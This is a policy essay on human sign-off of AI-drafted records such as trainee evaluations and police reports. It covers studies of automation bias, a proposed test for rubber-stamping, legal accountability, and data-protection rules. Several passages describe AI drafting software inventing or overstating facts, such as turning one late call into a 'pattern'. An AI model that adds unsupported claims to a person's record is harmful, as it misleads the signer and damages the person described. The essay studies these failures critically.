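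Nobody planted errors in this trial, so the share that the assistants caught is unknown, but we can estimate a rough maximum. An expert disagreed with 15.4% of the AI's judgments on 60 essays. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the suggestions they saw. If 15.4% of those suggestions were also wrong, the reversals could have corrected at most 73% of the errors (11.3 / 15.4). The true share would be lower if some of the reversals were mistaken.

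The assistants were also unusually well prepared. All had earned top grades in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback, and they had the whole essay in front of them. In Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, Xu Wang, one of the researchers, says that such tools can help "when people can verify and correct mistakes". To verify Wilk's draft, Farrow would have had to put it aside and read the forms.

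Ersozlu and colleagues studied a task closer to hers. Final-year student teachers in Australia must submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections to show they are fit to teach. Six assessors at one university each judged a portfolio unaided, then a different one with a tool built on GPT-4 that drafted comments and linked them to excerpts. They then held a moderation discussion, comparing their judgments so that they would all apply the same standard.

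The assessors' average time fell from 79 minutes to about 13. With the tool, they covered 6.8 of the seven teaching standards on average, compared with 5.3 without it, and 78% of their feedback cited evidence, up from 33%. The AI and the assessors reached different conclusions in 15% of the judgments compared. The assessors found these disagreements useful because they had to return to the portfolio and explain why they thought the evidence was or wasn't sufficient.

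These results are promising for feedback but provide little evidence about errors. The study had only six assessors, the two portfolios were different, everyone used the tool second, and nobody counted the mistakes that got through. Thirteen minutes is very little time to read a portfolio and check a draft against it, when assessors there normally spend three to four hours. The assessors said they saved time on writing, not on scrutiny, but the study can't confirm that.

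### What improves checking, and what doesn't

A warning is the easiest remedy, and many drafting tools already include one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people sorted images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to which colour of cell was more common. An AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours.

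| Experiment | What people read first | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | A general warning about errors and bias | about 17% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

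The first two experiments suggest that a warning helps, and that "20% wrong" may work better than "80% correct", although that difference was not significant. In the third experiment, however, the warning made no significant difference while the AI's advice was on the screen, and people with no advice made far fewer errors than either group that had it.

More than 80% of the people with AI advice in that experiment said they had noticed it making errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed it on many of the samples where it was wrong. Farrow would likewise learn from a warning on her screen that some drafts contain mistakes, but she would not know whether the one she is reviewing does.

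The warning may have had a delayed benefit. When the AI was later switched off, people who had seen the warning made errors on 15% of the difficult samples, not significantly different from the 6% among people who had never had advice. Unwarned people made errors on 24%, significantly more than the 6%. But this is weak evidence, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

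Another possibility is to choose sceptical reviewers. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions, after planting errors in some of the figures. Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

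Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey rather than assigning them. Sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as being more careful, so telling a manager to be sceptical may not have the same effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not help. When workers had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer. Accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a hospital should be wary of software that makes changing a sentence harder than accepting it.

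Brief training has a poor record so far. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module about AI at work, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy session did not significantly reduce students' reliance on wrong advice but did lead them to ignore correct advice more often. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), however, reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Some training may work, but an employer can't assume that an hour of it will make its managers good checkers.

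Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what the software shows beside the draft. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, whereas sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. This makes sense because an explanation is only more text from the same software, while a source gives the signer something to check the draft against.

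Finally, the signer can make a judgment before seeing the draft. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the remedies researchers have studied, but notes that most of them are for decisions rather than writing. Ersozlu and colleagues told their assessors to do this but didn't test whether it helped. The Michigan assistants said they did this of their own accord.

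Having reviewers write a short note of their own before reading the draft is still a promising idea for evaluations. If Farrow had first written "quiet, good with families, no safety concerns that I know of", the draft's "pattern of delayed escalation" would have contradicted her note and given her a reason to open the forms. Writing the note would take her a minute or two per trainee. It would not help if she had never worked with the trainee, and it could mislead her if her two weeks in September were unusual. The note could therefore prompt her to check the forms, but it could not replace them.

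### How better drafts can weaken review

Reviewers who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking, but this does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. For example, suppose a hospital group files 1,000 AI-drafted evaluations a year, each equally likely to contain a serious error.

| | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 50 (5%) | One half | 25 |
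| New software | 10 (1%) | One fifth | 8 |

Review has become much weaker, with doctors now catching only one fifth of the errors in the drafts, but the number of wrong records has fallen by two-thirds, to 8. Even if the doctors stopped reading the drafts altogether, there would be only 10. People who favour AI drafting could fairly say that a hospital should care about the number of wrong records, not the share of errors that doctors catch.

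That argument works only if the drafts have improved enough. Under the old arrangement, 2.5% of records still contained an error after review, so weaker review can undo the benefit of new software if more than 2.5% of its drafts contain errors. If 3% did and doctors caught only a tenth of the errors, 27 in 1,000 records would be wrong, slightly more than before. A hospital that knows only that its new drafts are better can't tell whether its final records are.

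Weak review also leaves the hospital unprepared for a change in the model. If the supplier switched to one that made errors in 5% of drafts, doctors who still caught only a fifth of the errors would let 40 wrong records through. They might take a long time to notice, since at the 1% rate Farrow's fourteen drafts a year would contain an error about once in seven years.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models how much a sensible reviewer would check. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one serious error, and that the chance of finding it in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time needed to find it. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, correcting an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later.

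A reviewer who knows the error rate and wants to minimise the total time, including that later cost, stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. This happens when the chance that the draft contains an uncaught error has fallen to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the draft is already below that, the reviewer does not check it. Applied to 1,000 drafts, the model gives these results:

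| Drafts with an error | Minutes spent checking each draft | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 |

In this model, cutting the error rate in drafts from 5% to 1% saves the reviewer eight minutes a draft but leaves just as many wrong records, because the reviewer checks less and cancels out the improvement. The records improve only once the drafts are good enough for the reviewer to stop checking. People don't calculate like this, but the model shows how a reasonable person could respond to better drafts without making the records any more accurate.

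The model also depends on the reviewer caring about the 600 minutes. With a personnel file, the subject loses most of that time, and the signer may never hear about it. If a mistake about Wilk would take only 20 minutes of Farrow's own time, the threshold would be 5 / (20 − 10), or 50%. If she considered only that time, she would have no reason to check drafts that were wrong 5% of the time.

A reviewer who overrates the software does worse still. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which checked figures in short business briefs. A reviewer given the drafter's true error rate let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, though it would be easy enough to repeat with them.

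### A test for rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping usually means signing without really reviewing. An institution can't observe whether a signer really reviewed the evaluation, and the two things it can most easily observe are poor substitutes.

The number of edits a reviewer makes doesn't reliably show whether she caught errors. Farrow changed "inconsistent" to "variable" and added a sentence about kindness, so the software would have logged two edits although she had corrected nothing. A low count is just as hard to interpret. In the Michigan trial, assistants reversed an average of 4.74 AI judgments per first draft on the first assignment and 0.67 on the second. Lu and colleagues think the AI's judgments improved because the second assignment had a clearer marking guide. But the count could also have fallen because the assistants became less careful.

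The time a signer takes is a little more useful. A doctor who signs a 300-word evaluation in ten seconds has not compared it with eleven forms. But a longer time does not prove much, since the signer may have left the draft open during a phone call. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below .04), although slower workers did somewhat better after adjustment for other characteristics.

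A better measure is the catch rate, meaning the share of deliberately planted errors that a signer corrects. An institution needs a second figure as well, because a signer who rewrote every sentence would catch everything. That figure is the false correction rate, the share of sound statements that the signer deletes or changes in substance. These invented results show why both are necessary:

| | Planted errors corrected | Sound statements changed | Likely explanation |
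|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | Signs nearly anything |
| Dr B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | Checks the draft |
| Dr C | 9 of 20 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | Edits a lot, but can't tell right from wrong |

By this definition, a signer is rubber-stamping if their catch rate is below a minimum the institution set beforehand, or is no higher than their false correction rate. Dr A's catch rate would fall below any sensible minimum. Dr C made by far the most edits, but their catch rate is no higher than their false correction rate. Whatever courts count as human involvement, a later reader can learn little from either doctor's signature about whether the evaluation is true.

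The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 82% of misspelled or mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Axon's flying squirrel is even easier to spot than a typo. Catching it can show that an officer read the report, but not that the officer compared it with what happened.

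To test reviewers of trainee evaluations, a hospital could alter drafts by turning one event into a pattern, adding an event that appears on no form, removing an important favourable remark, or making a serious incident sound minor. Two senior doctors should agree beforehand that each change is a real error and that the source material is enough to reveal it. The hospital should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, because a combined rate could hide a poor result on omissions behind a good one on invented events.

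Measuring the catch rate would also take a fair number of planted errors. If a doctor corrects 10 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. Farrow signs only fourteen evaluations a year, so the hospital would have to combine results from many doctors or have her review old cases in a separate session.

Testing doctors in a separate session is safer, but those who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. Planting errors in live drafts avoids this, but the hospital must then remove any that the signer misses before it files the evaluation. The errors should also be rare. If every second draft contained one, doctors would soon start looking for them, and the test would no longer measure how carefully they normally check.

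The hospital can then vary the conditions to find out why signers miss errors. It could give one group links to the forms, ask another to write down a judgment first, and give a third twice as much time. If the links raise the catch rate and the extra time doesn't, Farrow's main problem was that the evidence was too hard to reach.

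## Who is legally answerable for a signed AI draft

Signing a draft makes Farrow answerable for it, whether or not she caught its errors. Being answerable can mean being able to explain the evaluation, being liable for it, or having had the power to decide otherwise. All three were usually true when she wrote evaluations herself, but with an AI draft she may only be liable.

Farrow can't explain the phrase "pattern of delayed escalation" because the software chose it. She had the authority to delete it but no reason to until she opened the forms, so her power to decide otherwise was mostly formal. Her signature does make her the person to blame if the phrase turns out to be false.

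Legal liability often falls on the institution instead. European data protection law places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the hospital. Under English law, employers have also owed a duty of care to the subjects of their references since *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (House of Lords, 1994). A hospital that carelessly passed on a false criticism might therefore have to compensate Wilk, if he found out about it and could prove that it lost him a job.

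Suppliers tend to face less liability. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in positions like Farrow's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

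One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many people blamed on the operators. A light on the control panel had led the operators to think that a valve was shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut it.

The comparison fits Farrow only partly, because she could have looked at the forms, while the operators couldn't look at the valve. But the hospital bought software that didn't link to the forms, and it required an entry under "areas of development". If Wilk complained, the hospital could reprimand Farrow without changing the software or the requirement.

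A wrong phrase in a personnel file may never come to light, unlike a nuclear accident, which is hard to miss. If the error stays hidden, only Wilk is harmed. This weakens the argument, which supporters of sign-off can make, that a signer who expects blame will check more carefully.

### How a signature can remove safeguards

European law has treated judgments by software as a special case for decades. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, now restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person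 explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Britain loosened its version on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now take most solely automated decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The rules are stricter for decisions that use special category data, such as health information. The *Data Protection Act 2018* has similar rules for law enforcement, but they cover only decisions with an adverse effect. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a human promptly reconsiders the decision.

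All these rules apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. If Farrow's review counts as meaningful, Wilk loses the specific right to contest the evaluation but keeps his general rights to see and correct his data. The hospital therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to get a signature on every draft.

This makes some sense, since a right to human intervention adds little when a careful person has already intervened. But Wilk can't tell from the signature alone whether anyone did.

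The distinction matters even more in social care, because an assessment of someone's needs nearly always includes health information. If a social worker's review of an AI-drafted assessment turned out to be a formality, the council would need, in addition to safeguards, either the resident's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority for the decision.

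Permanent records will also contain evaluations from before and after the change in British law. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive. The stricter Article 22 therefore presumably still governs decisions made before February 2026.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published draft tests on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The table applies the draft's five criteria to Farrow.

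| What the reviewer should do or have | Farrow's review of Wilk's draft |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can change the outcome | She read the draft before filing it |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Doubtful, if nobody told her that it produces a weakness for every trainee |
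| Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | No, because she did not open the forms |

Farrow's review would probably fail because of the forms. The ICO contrasts a token review with one it accepts as meaningful, in which a personnel manager examines an employee's clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. That manager's task is much easier than Farrow's because a clocking-in record is short and entirely factual.

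A reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision, and the ICO does not accept occasional spot checks instead. A hospital that tested its software rigorously but checked only one draft in ten would therefore still owe safeguards to the trainees whose drafts nobody checked, while a hospital that had tested nothing could avoid the safeguards if its doctors read every draft against the forms. The criteria also don't measure how many errors a reviewer catches, so a diligent doctor who misses most of them could meet all five.

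These tests are not final. The consultation on them closed on 29 May 2026, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform the regulator's planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Ministers could also change the tests, because the legislation lets them specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

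### What the regulator found among recruiters

The ICO has already found employers who misjudged how much their staff were involved. The same day it published the draft tests, it released a report on automated recruitment based on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

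The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of those employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator often disagreed. *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, gives the example of a hiring manager who shortlists whichever candidates the AI scored highest, without anyone considering whether the scores are right.

Many employers who thought the rules didn't apply to them had not put the required safeguards in place. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that the conflict between saving time and involving a person was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. Many employers had ordinary procedures for challenging a recruitment decision, and the regulator thought they could build on these.

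This evidence applies only partly to appraisals. The employers volunteered, the report did not examine what happened to candidates, and one of its examples is a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. A manager who reviews eight people she works with daily knows much more about them than a recruiter knows about applicants. Farrow barely worked with Wilk, so Farrow's position is closer to the recruiter's.

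The findings also cast doubt on official figures. In 2024 only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) infers from this that many systems keep some human involvement, since many organisations call their systems "decision support". But the recruiters often used that label wrongly. The same document cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures don't show what the checking consisted of.

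### Nominal review in the Uber cases

Uber drivers brought the best-known case on nominal human review after the company deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

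The ruling is useful to people in Wilk's position because the court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done. A hospital in a similar case would need more than a signature to show that. But Uber's reviewers were handling suspicions about drivers they had presumably never met, and a court might accept less evidence from a doctor who had worked with the trainee.

A much larger Uber case settles less about signed drafts than the size of the fine suggests. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had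 told drivers too little about the automation.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, gives the authority's reason as the "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. Uber disputes the decision and says its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed, and if the court finds that people did review some of the deactivations, it may have to decide whether those reviews were meaningful.

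### Whether officials must understand the software

The test in data protection law is whether a person was involved in the decision. English public law also requires that person to know enough to decide. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty includes knowing enough about the AI system whose advice an official follows.

The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped the previous council's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensive schools. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with selecting pupils for the grammar schools, so the education secretary doubted that the council could do it in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

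Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not done so. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and he had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

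Huq applies the same reasoning to AI. An official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation needs to know whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much they should find out would depend on the statute and how much the decision relies on the system. On this argument, a council whose staff base care decisions on AI-drafted assessments should know, for example, whether the software tends to understate women's illnesses, as Gemma did.

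Later cases limit the duty to inquire. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that deciding what to investigate is mainly up to the authority. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It is not sufficient that further inquiry would have been sensible. A council could argue that a supplier's pilot results and a social worker's review gave it reasonable grounds to think it knew enough.

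The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that such a lenient standard is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability may become so central to a decision that ignoring it is irrational. In a 2019 case, the Court of Appeal said that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion. That would help someone challenging a care assessment, because these assessments usually leave a good deal to the official's judgment.

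Others read the duty in a similar way. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were. The closest application to drafting is Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). It finds that there was no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. Open Rights Group campaigns on digital rights, and its opinion is not a court judgment.

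If courts accepted Huq's argument, they would move towards the validation position. A council can test a language model once and tell its staff where it fails, which an individual social worker can't do. The duty would not apply to private employers such as Citi, and it would probably not help Wilk even if his hospital were public, because English courts usually treat employment disputes as matters of contract. Where the duty applies, a court can set the decision aside and have the authority decide again, which gives the subject a better-informed decision but rarely any money.

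### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human review and seldom exempts a system because a person reviews its output. The Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate students' learning or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override them. Schools and employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements concern what overseers are equipped to do, so a signer with the training and authority could still approve a wrong draft.

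A supplier can claim an exemption if its system only prepares material for an assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. Software that tidies a letter Farrow wrote would probably qualify. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and EU law counts automated analysis of someone's performance at work as profiling. Software that turns Wilk's forms into a judgment of his performance seems to profile him.

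General chatbots are harder to classify because their suppliers don't sell them for appraisals. An employer that adapts one for appraisals may take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. A manager who pastes notes into a chatbot without telling anyone is unlikely to know that this could happen.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

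### American employment rules

American rules vary by state and sometimes by city. In some places, as in Europe, human review can exempt a tool from the rules, while in others it makes no difference.

| Rule | Start | What it covers | Does human review remove the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring tools | July 2023 | Scores, classifications or recommendations that substantially assist or replace discretion in hiring or promotion | Often |
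| California's civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Systems that make employment decisions or help people make them | No |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions | No |
| California's privacy regulations | January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, including those on pay, promotion and dismissal | Yes |

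Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement much as the ICO's draft does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. New York City's law may exclude AI-drafted evaluations for a different reason. It applies to scores, classifications and recommendations, and a page of prose is not obviously any of these.

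The Illinois law and California's civil rights regulations mainly concern discrimination, although Illinois also requires employers to disclose their use of AI to workers. Neither would help a trainee whose evaluation was simply wrong. Wilk would have to show that the software treated some protected group worse, which he could hardly do with one file.

### Is an evaluation on file a decision?

Farrow could object that she only described a trainee, and that a hospital committee decided five years later whether to let him practise there.

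The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar defence on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, argued that the banks that bought its scores made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the bank usually can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to do so.

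Wilk is in much the same position. The credentials committee can't explain the phrase "pattern of delayed escalation", but its members may have discussed his application for an hour, so people were clearly involved in their decision. If that is the only decision that counts, no legal review covers how the phrase got into his file.

But SCHUFA's score was a number that no person had reviewed. Wilk would have to show first that Farrow's review was nominal, and then that the committee drew strongly on her evaluation. The committee could reply that it had also interviewed him and read his references. British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

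The ICO's draft reaches a similar result more directly. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what people do or engage someone's rights. An evaluation meets that definition as soon as Farrow files it. The draft also lists effects on promotion, grades and professional standing among the significant effects. Human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, so the committee's careful discussion five years later could not make up for an inadequate review in June.

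The argument is stronger for some records than for others. A grade or an Education, Health and Care Plan changes a child's position as soon as the school or council issues it. Notes for a trainee's development change little until somebody uses them for another purpose, and perhaps nobody can tell when the notes are written whether that will happen.

| Law | Is the evaluation itself a decision? | What would settle it |
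|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Probably, if review was nominal and a later reader relied heavily on it | A Court of Justice ruling on a written evaluation that someone had signed |
| UK GDPR | Yes, on the ICO's draft definition, if it has a significant effect | A court ruling on the same facts |
| The *Tameside* duty | Usually not, since judges review the official decision that relied on it | A ruling on whether the official had to ask how reliable the software was |
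| EU AI Act | It makes little difference, because the Act covers systems that evaluate people | A ruling on whether drafting an appraisal is only preparation |
| California's privacy regulations | Probably not, but a promotion based on it is | A ruling on a manager who relied on little except the draft |

The most useful test case for the European laws would have a signer who had read the draft but not the evidence behind it, a later reader who relied on the result, and proof of what the signer did. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. Farrow's hospital kept only the signed text, so Wilk could not prove that her review was nominal and the hospital could not disprove it.

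## What the record must show and how its subject can correct it

Farrow's hospital could have kept a drafting trail, meaning a record of the AI draft, its inputs, the model version and the signer's edits. The debate over whether institutions should keep one is most developed in American policing, where it centres on Axon's Draft One.

### From audio to signed report

Draft One works from the sound on a body-camera recording. If an officer saw something and nobody mentioned it aloud, the draft can't include it unless the officer adds it. According to the May 2026 guide from Axon, a draft is available five minutes after the recording stops, and the process runs like this:

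1. The officer picks one or more recordings, which the software has already transcribed.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length, from about 200 words to 800.
3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or dictate them, and the software works them into the narrative.
4. The software writes the draft, with marked gaps where the audio did not supply a fact.
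5. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text and types their name under a statement. The default wording declares that the report matches the officer's recollection and that the officer is willing to testify to its accuracy.

Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. The software blocks any report that still has a marked gap, and a police force can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the quota by reordering sentences. Where the force uses another company's records system, officers copy the text across, and they can copy up to half of it in small pieces before they have to sign. Officers with a new type of user account can read the footage's transcript but can't play the footage until an administrator allows it, so they could certify a narrative without being able to check it against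 the video.

### The dispute over saved drafts

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the software had written.

Axon had been open with its customers about not storing the original draft. One of its product managers told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon kept only the version that an officer submitted to Axon's records system. Another Axon manager pointed out that nobody makes officers save every version they type in a word processor. EFF replied that those versions are all one person's writing, whereas Draft One gives officers text they didn't write. EFF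 has the stronger argument, because when officers revise their own writing, the discarded and final versions are at least both their own account.

Axon also said that it logged the software's use. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not the draft's text. They were hard to search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each Draft One report, so it was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months with a keyword search.

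The missing drafts could matter in court. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence they hold that suggests innocence. If an AI draft included a suspect's alibi and the officer removed the alibi from the report, the defence would want that draft. Stanley asks whether this duty covers AI drafts, and warns that if courts decide it does, judges could dismiss charges and defendants could challenge old convictions.

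Since December 2025, Axon has let American police forces save the original draft, a feature it says it built to support new laws. The feature is off by default and keeps only the text the officer saw before inserting it into the report. Anyone who has both the draft and the report can compare them, but can't see the edits in between.

A saved draft does not fully show what the software contributed, because the software stores the fact that the officer typed or dictated something before it wrote the draft, but not what the officer entered. If the draft says that a man clenched his fists, the officer might have dictated that, or the model might have made it up. The audio would not settle the question, because clenching fists makes no sound.

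### What state laws require

Utah legislated first, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect that May. It requires a disclaimer on any police record that AI helped to write, and the record's author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, enacted through SB 524, has applied since January 2026 and goes further. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026), introduced that month, would add a record of edits.

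| | Utah | California | Virginia bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that AI was used | Yes | Yes, naming the program | Yes, naming the program |
| Signed certification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First draft kept as long as the report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the footage used | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record of later edits | No | No | Yes |
| Model version and instructions | No | No | No |

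The omission in the last row is serious. A defence lawyer cannot tell from the name "Draft One" which language model wrote the text, and a new version of a model can evaluate the same material quite differently.

Under California's law, an AI draft also does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once said. The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts from camera recordings or dictation, but it may not cover a chatbot that drafts from an officer's typed notes.

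Compliance also depends on the settings a police force chooses. Axon lets a force delete saved drafts automatically when it deletes the linked footage. If a California force keeps reports longer than footage, using this setting would break the law, and Axon advises such forces to keep all drafts indefinitely.

Apart from Washington, few states have followed. A second Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made police forces publish which safeguards they had switched on, including minimum editing and planted errors. It passed the state Senate 28 to 0 but did not pass the House, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) reports that Wyoming had no rule on disclosure or saved drafts in August, when three of its police departments were testing such software.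 At the end of November, New York lawmakers were still weighing how much oversight police AI needs, according to Wooten's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### A label, a saved draft or a full trail

Utah's law requires a label, and California's requires a saved draft. A full trail would add the inputs, the model version and every edit. These three levels of disclosure would have revealed different things about Wilk's evaluation.

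| What the hospital keeps | What an outsider could find out | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Software helped to write the evaluation | Which sentences are Farrow's |
| The first draft as well | The software wrote "pattern of delayed escalation", and Farrow changed one word and added a sentence | Whether there was a pattern |
| The full trail | Only one of eleven forms mentions a late call | Anything the supervisors never wrote down |

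A saved draft would show who wrote the phrase, which matters to anyone deciding whom to blame. Wilk mainly needs to show that the phrase is wrong, and for that he needs the forms. An institution that can keep only one thing besides the signed text should probably keep the source material, though most of the political argument has been about drafts.

Labels are still worth having, since experienced readers can't spot AI drafting. The 92 senior officers did no better than chance at identifying Draft One reports, yet they rated those reports as less accurate. According to SmarterArticles, the difference was enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. With labels, the officers would at least know which reports to compare with the footage. Labels won't help much if every document carries one, because a label like Utah's looks the same whether the software wrote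 the whole narrative or one paragraph.

One reason to record the model and its instructions is practical. If a hospital discovers that one version of its software described single events as patterns, it can use those records to find every evaluation that version drafted. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that in policing, the companies whose software drafts reports often sell other police equipment, so they have an interest in how the reports describe it. He presents slanted reports as a risk, not as something a company has produced, but an outsider could not rule them out without seeing the instructions.

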